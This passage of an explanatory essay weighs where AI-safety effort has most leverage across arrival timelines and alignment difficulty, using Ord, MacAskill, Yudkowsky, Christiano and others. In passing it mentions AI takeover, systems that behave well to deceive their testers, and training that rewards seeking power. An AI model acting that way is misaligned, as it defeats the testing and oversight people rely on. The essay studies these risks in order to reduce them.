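But growth raises a planner's leverage only if her resources grow faster than the total work on the problem. This is because Cotton-Barratt's first model assumes logarithmic returns, so the value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total. In the earlier comparison between AI arriving in three years and in ten, growth of 10 to 25% a year would multiply her resources by 1.9 to 4.8 over the extra seven years. If the field does the same amount of work each year, the later problem gets 3.3 times as much work in total, so her leverage there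 is 0.6 to 1.4 times what it would be on the early problem. If the field's yearly work doubles every two years, the later problem gets 17 times as much, and her leverage falls to between 0.1 and 0.3 times. Later arrival therefore gives her more leverage only if her own resources grow quickly while everybody else's effort stays fairly flat, which would be odd if her community does much of the field's work.

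Even allowing for growth, MacAskill and Taylor think people can probably cut takeover risk by more if AI comes early. If it comes later, they expect governments and philanthropists to put more into the problem as they learn about it, and less risk to remain for anyone to remove.

### Researchers, funders and people working on the quality of the future

Because these effects differ between resources, MacAskill and Taylor give different advice to different people. They think work against takeover has the most leverage if full automation comes in two to ten years. They advise experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately to aim at the early end of that range. Skilled people would be scarcer than money in an early scenario, and they could plausibly cut risk there by the extra 30 to 50% needed to make up for the lower value of the future.

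They advise funders to aim closer to 2035, since it is hard to find projects that could make good use of tens of billions of dollars at short notice. But Forethought notes that a slump in AI could crash the value of AI companies, and that this is more likely if timelines are long. A donor whose wealth is in those companies may therefore have least to give in the slow scenarios where her money would be most useful, unless she sells some shares beforehand.

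People who work on making a future without takeover better, for instance by preventing coups or helping society reason well, should tentatively focus on scenarios where AI arrives more than ten years from now, such as in 2045. Their trajectory impact depends on the chance of avoiding takeover, which MacAskill and Taylor expect to be higher if AI comes later. More people will have worked on safety by then, and slower progress will make it easier to use weaker, trusted AI systems to control stronger ones. But they acknowledge that today's systems may be unusually safe because they learn so much about human values from human writing, and later systems may not work the same way.

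The size of this effect depends on how likely takeover is in the early scenario. If the chance of avoiding it were 60% after early arrival and 90% after late arrival, the same improvement would be worth 1.5 times as much in the late scenario. If the chance were already 90% after early arrival, even certainty later would add only 11%. The effect therefore matters little to somebody who thinks takeover unlikely. Her choice of date depends mostly on how large an improvement she could make in each scenario, which Forethought leaves open. Later arrival gives people more time to understand problems such as AI-enabled coups, which have had only a few years of public analysis. But people in AI safety now have close ties to the leading companies, and they may lose that influence if governments or Chinese companies come to lead AI development. In the 60% and 90% case, losing a third of their ability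 to improve the future would cancel the advantage of late arrival.

The two authors also disagree about how good the future is likely to be, which affects how much effort should go into improving it. On MacAskill's figure for 2035, removing 1 percentage point of takeover risk adds about 0.07 points of value on the 100-point version of his scale. On Taylor's, it adds 0.27. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 80%, raising the value of a future without takeover by 1 point adds 0.8 points whichever of them is right. That point might be much harder to gain than a point of takeover risk. Still, someone as pessimistic about the future as MacAskill has more reason to try, and so more reason to plan for later arrival. (This is the counterargument that Greenblatt takes most seriously, though he doesn't accept it.)

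### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord's argument starts from uncertainty about the arrival date. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, he gives two reasons to spread one's probability over many years. The first is that well-informed people still disagree. Anyone with a narrow forecast must think nearly everyone who disagrees is wrong, but when two equally good experts disagree, the other one is closer to the truth about half the time.

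The second reason is that the forecasters are very uncertain. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, yet his distribution, as reproduced by Ord, peaked in 2028, gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and had an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. By the summer, Ord told Wiblin in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, the interval had narrowed to between nine months and 14 years, which he still considered broad. In November, after both pieces appeared, the AI Futures forecasters shifted their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher towards 2027. That shift weakens the second reason somewhat, though it concerns a narrower milestone than Ord's.

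Wiblin was nervous about relying on these late dates. Forecasters who spend most of their time modelling rapid progress may add a long tail without much thought. They also often leave unclear whether they mean that the technology will be hard to build or that something like a war will delay it. Ord replied that for many plans the date that matters is when people *will* have such AI, not when they could have had it. A researcher deciding whether to look for fundamentally new alignment methods gets the extra years whether they come from a technical obstacle or a moratorium.

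That seems right about the time available, but the two kinds of delay may give her different leverage. A moratorium would probably mean that governments already took the danger seriously, so others would be doing more of the work. After a long technical delay, the field might have less support than it has now. Ord worries that if years pass without a great transformation, people will regard the warnings as discredited.

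He expects the world to change in many other ways if AI comes in 2035 rather than 2028. Export controls on chips could backfire by giving China 13 years to build its own industry. High unemployment could make voters much more willing to restrict AI. Trying to build a European alternative to American AI would be pointless with two years left, but could be among the most important projects with ten.

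He recommends that people planning for later arrival do less work that depends on the details of today's companies and politics, and be more open to approaches that would fail now. He also advises them not to compromise their values to please whoever is currently in charge, and to avoid saying things that will make the field look foolish if AI comes late.

### When a slow project beats a quick one

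Ord thinks that people working on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, building a movement or rising through a government department. Such projects can have far more impact than anything a person could finish this year. In 2009, he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. By his account, more than 10,000 people have joined, and together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had by giving alone. AI governance was once an idea that he had to ask a colleague to explain, and about ten years later it was a field with hundreds of practitioners. Both examples are successes, though, and he doesn't estimate how many similar projects failed.

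His own books are a more modest example. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared that AGI was too close, and afterwards he thought there was no time for another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, publish it and have people read it. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within those five years. If the book would be useless in that case, it still has 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have.

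The 20% loss is not the whole cost of writing the book, because the author gives up some quicker project that would have helped if AI came early. Suppose that the quick project achieves 1 unit of good if transformative AI takes more than five years, and *L* units if it comes sooner. The slow project achieves *m* units, but only if AI takes more than five years. With *p* as the chance that AI comes within five years, the slow project is better when

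m > 1 + L × p/(1 − p)

The table shows how many times as much good the slow project must do in the late scenario for the two to be equal.

| Quick project's leverage if AI comes early (L) | 20% chance within five years | 50% chance within five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 15 | 4.75 | 16 |

At Ord's 20%, a slow project that would do ten times as much good as the quick one is the better choice in every row. He told 80,000 Hours that it isn't uncommon for people to have such an option, especially when considering a career change. At 50%, which is Greenblatt's figure for full automation of AI R&D within five years, the quick project is better if early leverage is 15 times as high. A book that would do only twice as much good as the quick project is worth writing at 20% if early leverage is less than four times as high. At 50%, it is worth writing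 only if early work has no extra leverage.

Ord accepts that early work has this advantage. In *Broad Timelines*, he says direct work on safety and governance is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and in some cases this matters more than the chance of finishing too late. He guesses that people whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time, after accounting for AI timelines. He makes an equivalent guess in the interview, where he says about half of the plans that would produce results in the 2030s should give way to shorter ones.

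Ord objects to telling everybody to work only on things that will have an effect within a year or so, though Wiblin had not heard anyone go quite that far. Ord thinks governments make the opposite and bigger mistake of paying too little attention to early arrival. He isn't sure that the AI safety field has overcommitted to short timelines, since it is hard to know what everyone is doing.

### Work that has to start early

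People preparing for late arrival cannot always wait. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asked which kinds of work are worth more when done early. He began with a reason for delay, the nearsightedness that Cotton-Barratt later included in his model. Someone who spends ten years on a distant danger may find that she chose the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or that others would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

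He then described kinds of work that lose value if people put them off:

- **Course setting:** working out which direction a field should take, because a change of direction does more good the earlier it comes.
- **Self-improvement:** training, better management or political influence, because people then have longer to use what they gained.
- **Growth:** raising money or recruiting, because new supporters can bring in others.
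- **Research in many stages:** work where each step depends on the one before, because adding more people at the end can't replace the missing years.

He thought an early hour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could be worth ten times as much as a later one, and that an early hour of movement building might produce a hundred hours of work later. Poor foresight also matters less when building up money, supporters and influence, because people can later use them on whatever problem proves most important. He warned that a movement that grows too quickly may lose its core values or collapse. He was least certain about research that has to be done in stages, because he didn't know how many years ahead it must begin. The business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most.

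Specific research can still be worth doing early if it shows whether a danger is real, makes the subject respectable among academics or helps attract supporters. Ord counts these benefits as course setting or growth.

When Ord wrote this, he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. He suggested that the best careers might shift over the following decades from building the movement to gathering flexible resources, and finally to specialist technical work. His median for transformative AI is now 12 years away, so by his reasoning many more people should already be doing technical work. The shorter timeline also limits how much early work can grow. At 25% a year, the top of the range for effective altruism, an hour's work grows to the equivalent of about three hours in five years, but takes more than twenty years to grow to a hundred. Ord thinks transformative AI will more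 likely than not have arrived by then.

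## Why influence may be greatest where success is in doubt

Cotton-Barratt, Greenblatt and Forethought mainly compare scenarios by when advanced AI arrives. Scenarios also differ in how likely people are to keep AI safe, which affects leverage. If success is almost certain or almost impossible, one more person's work will rarely change the outcome. That work should matter most when success and failure are both likely, just as a vote matters most in a close election.

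### The logistic success curve

Suppose that making AI safe takes an amount of effort *D*, which nobody knows, and that people succeed if their total effort *x* is greater than *D*. The chance of success *p* is then the probability that *D* is below *x*. If beliefs about *D* follow a logistic distribution, which looks like the normal bell curve with fatter tails, then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − m)/s))

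where *m* is the median estimate of *D* and *s* measures how widely the estimates spread. As effort grows, *p* follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Its slope is

dp/dx = p(1 − p)/s

This is how much one more unit of effort adds to the chance of success. That unit turns failure into success only if *D* lies just above the total that everyone else contributes. In this model, that is most likely when *p* is 50%.

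| Chance of success | p(1 − p) | Influence relative to 50% | Gain from doubling the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 4% | 1.0 point |
| 10% | 0.09 | 36% | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 0.25 | 100% | 16.7 points |
| 90% | 0.09 | 36% | 4.7 points |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 4% | 0.5 points |

Influence is about 25 times as great when the chance of success is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. But it changes slowly in the middle, and is still three quarters of its maximum at 25% and 75%. So two people who put the chance of success at 30% and 60% nearly agree about influence, even though they disagree a lot about the danger.

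The last column shows the effect of doubling the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), for contributions too large to treat as one small step. Doubling the odds raises the chance of success more at 10% than at 90%, because it moves a project that starts at 10% closer to 50%, where small proportional increases in the odds have the most effect. The gain from doubling is largest when the initial chance is about 41%.

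An early version of the idea appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue about a company that wants to build trading drones and doesn't take security seriously. An investor asks a security expert to raise the company's chance of building a secure system from 0% to 10%. The expert replies that good advice might improve the odds from 1,000,000:1 against to 200,000:1 against. This fivefold improvement in the odds adds only 0.0004 percentage points to the company's chance of success, but the same improvement would raise a project's chance from 15% to 47%.

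### Agreeing about progress but not about danger

In this model, the logarithm of the odds (log odds) is (x − m)/s, so each unit of effort adds the same amount to it wherever people start. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used this in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's proposal to measure progress in log odds. He imagined that he put the risk of catastrophe at 20% while Yudkowsky put it at 99%, and that researchers then made a great advance, such as finding a practical way to understand what an AI model knows about the world. His own estimate might fall to 10%, and Yudkowsky's to 98%.

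The advance raises the odds of success from 4:1 to 9:1 in Christiano's view, a factor of 2.25, and from 1:99 to 1:49 in Yudkowsky's, a factor of about 2. They nearly agree about how much it helps with the problem. But it has a 10% chance of preventing a catastrophe in Christiano's view and a 1% chance in Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky thinks a catastrophe will probably happen with or without it.

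Another participant in the discussion compared this to a combination lock with an unknown number of dials. Learning the first digit makes a random guess ten times as likely to open the lock, whether it has three dials or ten. But the chance rises from 0.1% to 1% with three dials, while it stays negligible with ten.

Log odds are therefore useful for comparing two projects that face the same problem, but a planner can't use them to choose which scenario to work on. If she added up gains in log odds across scenarios, she would count doubling the odds from a million to one against as equal to doubling them from even. To compare scenarios, she has to convert the gains back into probabilities, which introduces the factor p(1 − p).

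### Weighting arrival years

A LessWrong user asked whether to plan for the median future or for the median among futures in which people solve alignment. The user gave artificial general intelligence a 70% chance of arriving within 20 years, but planned for roughly 30 years because most successes would probably involve a delay, for instance through an agreement to hold off building it.

One reply proposed weighting each arrival year by its probability times p(1 − p), where p is the chance of doom if AI arrives that year. It criticised planning only for worlds where alignment succeeds, because this gives most weight to the safest worlds, which need the least help. One could just as well plan only for worlds where alignment fails, since those need the most help. Some invented figures show how much the three rules can differ.

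| Arrival | Probability | Chance of success | Weight if one assumes success | Weight if one assumes failure | Weight using p(1 − p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 30% | 10% | 6% | 56% | 19% |
| Middle | 40% | 50% | 39% | 41% | 71% |
| Late | 30% | 95% | 55% | 3% | 10% |

A planner who assumes success puts over half the weight on late arrival, where efforts can remove at most a 5% risk of failure. The point about buying time still has some force, because the formula treats the arrival date as fixed. In this example, delaying AI from an early arrival to a middle one would raise the chance of success by 40 percentage points, and a planner who works on delay has to count that gain separately.

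The formula also leaves out neglectedness. Suppose that the log odds of success rise with the logarithm of total work *W*, which would fit a problem whose difficulty people can't guess to within a factor of ten. One more unit of work then raises the chance of success, p, by an amount proportional to p(1 − p)/W. If the chance of success is 10% after early arrival and 50% after late arrival, early work has more leverage only if the late problem will get more than 2.8 times as much work in total. If the early chance is 1%, the late problem must get over 25 times as much. If work doubles every two years, ten years of work is only 17 times as much as three years, which would not be enough in the 1% case.

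This qualifies Greenblatt's claim that greater danger gives most kinds of work more leverage. Raising takeover risk from 10% to 40% increases p(1 − p) from 0.09 to 0.24, but raising the risk further, to 90%, brings p(1 − p) back down to 0.09.

### Applying the rule to alignment difficulty

The AI company Anthropic reached a similar conclusion without the formula in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which describes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic ones, existing techniques, including training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are already largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

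Anthropic said that safety research was "most likely to have an outsized impact" in the intermediate scenarios. If the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios were equally likely, with success chances of 99%, 50% and 1%, the intermediate one would get 93% of the weight. But Anthropic also planned for a pessimistic scenario, in which it would collect evidence that safety techniques don't work and sound the alarm. It said it should act as though it might be in such a scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise, since the worst scenarios could look like the best ones until very powerful systems existed.

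One reader objected that these plans can conflict. Quickly building more capable models to study them is acceptable if alignment is easy but very risky if it is nearly impossible. The rule can't resolve this conflict because p(1 − p) gives the size of a push's effect but not its direction. If a project helps in the intermediate scenario but does harm in the pessimistic one, its effect in the pessimistic scenario has to be counted as negative.

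Anthropic's researchers have since become more hopeful about current systems, though not about the hardest part of the problem. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) calls most current language models pretty well aligned. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, compares the problem's possible difficulty to building a steam engine, running the Apollo programme or settling P versus NP, an open question in mathematics. He expects people to solve alignment if it is only as hard as the steam engine. He thinks it is still very possible that it is as hard as Apollo, because researchers can check today's models by reading their output and so have not yet had to oversee anything smarter than themselves.

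Early in 2024, Hubinger had given probabilities that each of three sources of misalignment would be catastrophic:

- Initial training on text: 5–10%, which he had lowered to 1–5% by late 2025.
- Further training that accidentally brings out a misaligned character: 10–15%.
- Training on long tasks in the world, such as running a company, which rewards seeking power and resources: 20–25%. This still worries him most, and he thinks developers have done little of it so far.

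If the last two figures still hold and the three sources are independent, the chance that at least one is catastrophic is between 29% and 39%. If we take that as the chance of failure, p(1 − p) is more than four fifths of its maximum.

A reply to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* disputes its claim that there is little evidence about the hard parts of alignment. The reply's author thinks today's systems already show that intelligence need not look like ruthless optimisation.

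Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, was more hopeful still. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he says he has never been so optimistic. Simple additions to training had removed nearly all of one kind of misbehaviour from the company's models in tests. He also says researchers are still working "on easy mode", since they can read and understand what the models do, and that aligning superintelligence remains unsolved. But he thinks people only need to build an AI that they can trust and that does alignment research as well as they do, and it can then work on the rest. If he is right, people working now have a much lower threshold to reach than aligning superintelligence themselves.

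Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Given his beliefs, his decision followed the rule. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, which reduces p(1 − p) to between a fifth and a third of its earlier value. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, where p(1 − p) is still three quarters of its maximum.

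According to Transformer, Greenblatt has written that the risk seems "very elastic to how much people try", and that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring it down to 7%. This is more useful to a planner than a probability alone because it is a direct claim about how much effort changes the risk.

Easy alignment might also leave more to do than the rule suggests. One critic of Hubinger's steam engine case argued that developers could still fail by rushing, and guessed that the chance of extinction would be 10% even if alignment were easy and today's techniques carried over to superintelligence. That would leave a 90% chance of success, where influence is nine times what it is at 99%.

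### The case for harder worlds

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues for working on harder cases than Anthropic's intermediate ones. Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks that if this works for AI alignment, people probably survive, so anyone who wants to improve the odds of survival should mostly work on worlds where it fails.

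He gives several ways it could fail. AI might improve so suddenly that the first attempt has to work, or a system might behave well to deceive the people testing it. Training can also hide problems. He compares training on human ratings to a manager who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. The programmers stop the messages from appearing, so the software fails silently and nobody knows what to fix. People may also not know what to look for. An AI could design a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, and people might not think to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb.

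The argument is right about half of the rule. If trial and error makes success almost certain, more effort can add little. But the worlds where it fails deserve the attention only if people have some other way to succeed there. Suppose that trial and error works in 60% of worlds, with a 95% chance of success, and fails in the other 40%, with a 5% chance. The harder worlds then contain 93% of the danger, but their weight is 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.019, compared with 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0285 for the easier ones. The weights would be equal if the chance of success in the harder worlds were about 8%, and at 20% the harder worlds would have a weight of 0.064 and get most of the attention.

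Wentworth's examples suggest that many of the harder worlds are not hopeless, since people can avoid paying for hidden errors once they recognise the mistake. Failure also comes in degrees. Researchers can sometimes find a version of a hard problem that they can test ideas on, and Hubinger wants to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to keep getting feedback when a model's behaviour no longer reveals enough. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether people could start with a fairly powerful AI that mostly accepts correction and carefully improve it until it always does. The author still thinks trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail. Work that restores feedback could do a lot of good in a hard world, but the case for it rests on that possibility, not on how dangerous the world is.

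### How much depends on the curve

The 25-fold difference between 50% and 1% comes from the logistic distribution, which people use partly because it is mathematically convenient. Other distributions for the unknown threshold give very different answers. In this comparison, beliefs about the threshold are equally spread out in every scenario.

| Distribution of the threshold | Influence at 50% relative to 10% | Influence at 50% relative to 1% |
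| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 1 | 1 |
| Normal | 2.3 | 15 |
| Logistic | 2.8 | 25 |
| Cauchy (very fat tails) | 10 | 1,000 |

With effort on a logarithmic scale, the uniform case gives the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt derived from the threshold model in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). Each tenfold increase in work then adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of success, whether that chance starts at zero or 50%, so doubt gives no extra leverage as long as total effort stays within the plausible range.

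He also pointed out an exception in the version for the Global Priorities Project. A task might include a predictable part that takes 1,000 units of work and a part of unknown difficulty. Fewer than 1,000 units can't be enough, but many of the plausible thresholds may be just above that. Influence would then be high when the chance of success had barely begun to rise.

Influence can even be highest where success is least likely. Suppose that each unit of research has the same small, independent chance of a breakthrough that solves the whole problem. An extra unit matters only if all the others fail, so its value is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of success without it. If two scenarios differ only in how much work others do, an extra unit has about twice as much influence when p is 1% as when it is 50%.

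Leverage also depends on how widely estimates of the difficulty are spread. If *p* is 50% in two scenarios but the estimates are twice as widely spread in one of them, effort in that scenario has half the leverage.

### Averaging before applying the rule

Somebody who gives alignment a 50% chance of success may have far less than the maximum influence, because her 50% may be an average of very different scenarios. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that alignment is easy, with a 99% chance of success, and that it is nearly impossible, with a 1% chance. Her influence is 0.0099 in each case, and so 0.0099 overall. Applying the rule to her 50% average would give 0.25, which is about 25 times too high.

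The correct calculation finds p(1 − p) inside each scenario and then averages, weighting by probability. If *M* is the average chance of success,

average of p(1 − p) = M(1 − M) − variance of p

The variance can't be negative, so averaging first never understates influence. In the example, the variance is 0.2401, which is the whole difference between 0.25 and 0.0099. The estimates from Hubinger, Dalrymple and Amodei each combine easier and harder worlds, so the influence figures for them are upper limits within the logistic model.

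Dividing the scenarios more finely doesn't solve the problem. If a scenario specified the threshold exactly, success in it would be either certain or impossible, and p(1 − p) would be zero in every scenario. The formula stands in for the probability that the threshold lies just above the total effort people will make. It works for groups of worlds in which the remaining uncertainty about difficulty is roughly logistic. It doesn't work for the person who thinks alignment is either easy or nearly impossible, because their possible thresholds form two separate clusters and total effort falls in the gap between them.

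### An edge for one strategy only

How close a world is to the threshold between success and failure can also depend on which strategy one pursues. In the LessWrong thread on arrival years, one person recommended focusing on futures where humanity barely succeeds. Another replied that there is no single marginal future, because which future is marginal depends on the strategy and on what other people do.

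In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, technical research has almost no chance of making AI safe, so a technical researcher should give the scenario almost no weight. But a campaign to stop companies from building such systems might have a fair chance of success, and if so, a campaigner should give it a lot of weight. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, told an audience in December 2025 that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. On his view, another technical method may change little unless companies are required to use it, and the outcome in doubt is whether governments will regulate.

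## The case for planning in the world one expects

A pessimist who uses leverage weighting looks for scenarios in which her work could still change the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this search usually goes wrong. In April 2022, under the slogan "death with dignity", he argued that people should plan in the world they expect, even if they expect to fail there.

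He thought humanity's chance of surviving advanced AI was so low that doubling it would only take it "from 0% to 0%". He published the argument on 1 April, but a colleague who checked the wording with him said that only the title and one answer were jokes.

Part of Yudkowsky's argument is a dialogue with an imagined reader who has a clever scheme for saving the world, despite good reasons to think it can't work. The reader replies that if those reasons are right, everybody dies anyway, so all the expected value lies in worlds where the scheme works, and he may as well act as if he lives in one. His arithmetic would be correct if the scheme had no effect in any other world. Yudkowsky gives four reasons why people who think like this still end up with bad plans.

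### Nobody knows where the luck will come from

The first reason is Yudkowsky's view that if people survive, it will probably be because he was wrong about the problem in some way that made it easier, and because somebody was ready to take advantage of that. This requires people who have kept an accurate view of their situation and have the resources to act. For instance, he wanted a trustworthy team that could run large machine learning experiments without publishing them, since almost any lucky discovery would need such a team. But the luck is unlikely to take the particular form that someone's plan requires.

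Suppose there are 20 possible lucky breaks, each with a 0.5% chance, and at most one can happen. Someone who prepares for one break, and would have a 50% chance of turning it into survival, adds 0.25 percentage points to the chance of survival. Someone who builds skills and resources that give her a 10% chance of using whichever break happens adds one point. Preparing for a single break is better only if it is more than 20 times as effective when that break happens.

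Both of them get all their value from the 10% of futures in which something lucky happens, so Yudkowsky isn't telling anyone to ignore unlikely futures. He objects to choosing one in advance and planning as if it were certain. This is a good objection to staking everything on one technical idea. It is much weaker against giving extra weight to early arrival, which could happen in many different ways. Even Ord, whose timelines are broad, thinks there is a one in five chance of it happening within five years.

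### Convenient assumptions multiply

Yudkowsky's second reason is that people keep adding assumptions. Each time they meet another fact that would doom their plan, they assume it is false too. He says that if there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once, and that people who reason this way usually don't keep count of their assumptions.

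A researcher might assume that advanced AI is more than a decade away, that her method will still work on far more capable systems, that the leading company will adopt it, and that the company's rivals won't race ahead without using it. If she gives each assumption a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.

| Assumptions so far | Chance that all of them hold | Leverage needed to outweigh all other worlds |
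| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 2.3 times |
| 2 | 9% | 10 times |
| 3 | 2.7% | 36 times |
| 4 | 0.8% | 122 times |

The last column is the chance that at least one assumption fails divided by the chance that they all hold, the same calculation that gave a factor of four for a 20% scenario. The researcher needs only a modest advantage in leverage after one assumption but an enormous one after four, though she may still think of her plan as a 30% bet.

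Real assumptions are rarely independent. If slow progress also makes companies more careful and rivals less hurried, each assumption after the first might have a 60% chance given the ones before it. There would then be a 6.5% chance that all four hold, and the leverage needed would fall to 14 times. Yudkowsky has himself criticised people who split a claim into stages, give each one a probability and multiply the probabilities to get a tiny number, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. The remedy is to estimate each probability as if the earlier assumptions were true. The 0.8% is also only the chance of the world the researcher's plan is made for, and people might survive in other worlds by other means.

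A planner who writes down her assumptions and multiplies their probabilities correctly has answered this objection. Yudkowsky attributes the mistake to people escaping from unpleasant thoughts. That explanation fits some forms of leverage weighting better than others. Someone who plans for AI to arrive early is taking a more frightening scenario seriously, but she can still make comfortable assumptions within it, for instance that the company building the first dangerous system will want to use her work.

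### Promising schemes usually fail

His third reason is that plans for an untested domain nearly always look better than they are. He expects AI alignment to be like building rockets or securing computers, only worse. He would give a clever scheme that seemed certain to work in theory, even to him, perhaps a 50% chance of working in practice, and one that seemed to have a 40% chance in theory essentially none. He offers these figures as a judgement, without data.

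A steep discount to a plan's estimated chance of success can reverse a decision. Suppose a plan could prevent disaster only in a scenario with a 10% probability, and seems to have a 40% chance of succeeding there. It appears to reduce the probability of disaster by 4 percentage points. If its real chance of success is 2%, the reduction is 0.2 points, less than that from an ordinary project that reliably achieves 0.5 points. But projects aimed at the most likely scenario are untested too, and if every project deserves the same proportional discount, their ranking doesn't change. The objection therefore counts against favouring a scenario only when the plans for it are unusually speculative.

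Paul Christiano disputes the pessimism behind the discount in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks society has put so little work into alignment that people mostly don't know how hard it is, and that MIRI's failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that nobody can. He also says that when one version of an idea fails, Yudkowsky too quickly becomes pessimistic about the whole line of research, even though later researchers could choose different details. Christiano's view seems better for research that people can repeat and correct, and Yudkowsky's discount for plans that must work the first time.

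### Desperate schemes do harm

The fourth reason is that such schemes often make things worse. Yudkowsky thinks their proponents answer every objection by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise, and so never fix the problems the objections reveal. The schemes also take resources from people trying to improve the situation they actually expect. He gives the example of lying to supporters about how much hope there is. The lie might raise money, but if a real opportunity appeared later, the liars would need other people to believe and work with them.

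People who say "we're doomed anyway" assume that the chance of survival in the expected world is zero, so nothing can make it worse. Suppose instead that a planner gives her expected world a 90% probability, with a 2% chance of survival in it. She is considering a scheme that would add 5 percentage points to the chance of survival in the other 10% of worlds but halve it in the expected one. The scheme would gain 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points and lose 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it would lower the overall chance of survival by 0.4 points, even though survival in the expected world was already very unlikely.

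Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to violence in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). A higher risk of disaster makes an effective act more valuable, but it doesn't make an ineffective one work. In his analogy, killing puppies doesn't cure a child's cancer, however certain the diagnosis is. Attacking one AI company or researcher likewise wouldn't stop AI, because others would continue the work, and shutting down 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of the people. He calls instead for an international treaty that states enforce.

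Leverage weighting already counts such harm against a project, but a planner may leave out damage that is hard to estimate, such as lost trust.

### Raising the log odds instead

Yudkowsky's alternative is to stay in the expected world and choose whatever does most to raise the log odds of survival there. He calls the units "dignity", and a project that doubles the odds earns one bit of it. (The previous section explained the success curve on which he bases this.)

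The measure shows progress even when the chance of success is tiny. If the odds of survival are 1:1,024, ten doublings would make them even. The first would add only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival, while the tenth would add about 17, but the tenth depends on the nine before it. Yudkowsky expects a handful of projects to add only a few doublings, followed by more bad news. Three doublings would leave the odds at 1:128, still less than a 1% chance.

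If each plan's results are certain, the plan that adds most to the log odds also adds most to the probability, but the two measures can disagree when the results are uncertain. A commenter compared two plans, one equally likely to lead to a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival, and one certain to lead to a 0.5% chance. The first plan gives a higher overall chance of survival, 0.55%, but its average log odds are equivalent to a chance of only about 0.32%. Someone who maximised log odds would therefore choose the second plan, which is worse, and might even avoid learning facts that could make the odds more extreme.

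One reply compared the rule to betting. A gambler who expects many more opportunities shouldn't stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling her money, because if she lost she would have nothing left for later bets. Similarly, somebody in a nearly hopeless position might collect small improvements that build on each other. On this account, log odds are a short-term guide, and the probability of survival is still the goal.

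Another commenter noticed that counting in log odds removes a reason to prepare for being wrong. Suppose a pessimist gives 95% to a world with a 1% chance of survival and 5% to one with a 50% chance. A project that doubles the odds of survival in both worlds raises her overall chance of survival by 0.93 percentage points through the grim world and 0.83 through the hopeful one, so nearly half its value comes from a world she thinks is 19 times less likely. In log odds, the project adds one bit in either world, so the grim world would get 95% of the credit, and she would undervalue work that helps only if her pessimism is mistaken.

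Christiano agrees with part of Yudkowsky's advice. He says people shouldn't assume a specific world in which alignment is easy, because even if alignment is easy, they would probably have guessed the wrong reason. He recommends that anyone who thinks the situation looks hopeless try to raise log odds, as a more robust way to benefit from lucky breaks. But he is less pessimistic himself and thinks a lot of the chance of survival comes from easier worlds, since alignment could go well in many different ways. His own research still concentrates on cases where almost every factor turns out badly. Those cases aren't the world he expects either, but focusing on them makes sense if people will probably manage in the easier worlds without his help.

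### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted the strategy but wanted a more hopeful way to think about it, which he borrowed from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose if she only tries to limit the damage. She does better to work out her "outs", the cards that could still win her the game, and play so that she wins if she draws one.

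Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, but that the difference in mindset mattered because the word "dying" discourages people. He reported that constant predictions of failure had hurt a leading alignment researcher's motivation. *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us* uses both phrases for the institute's later campaign to halt AGI research.

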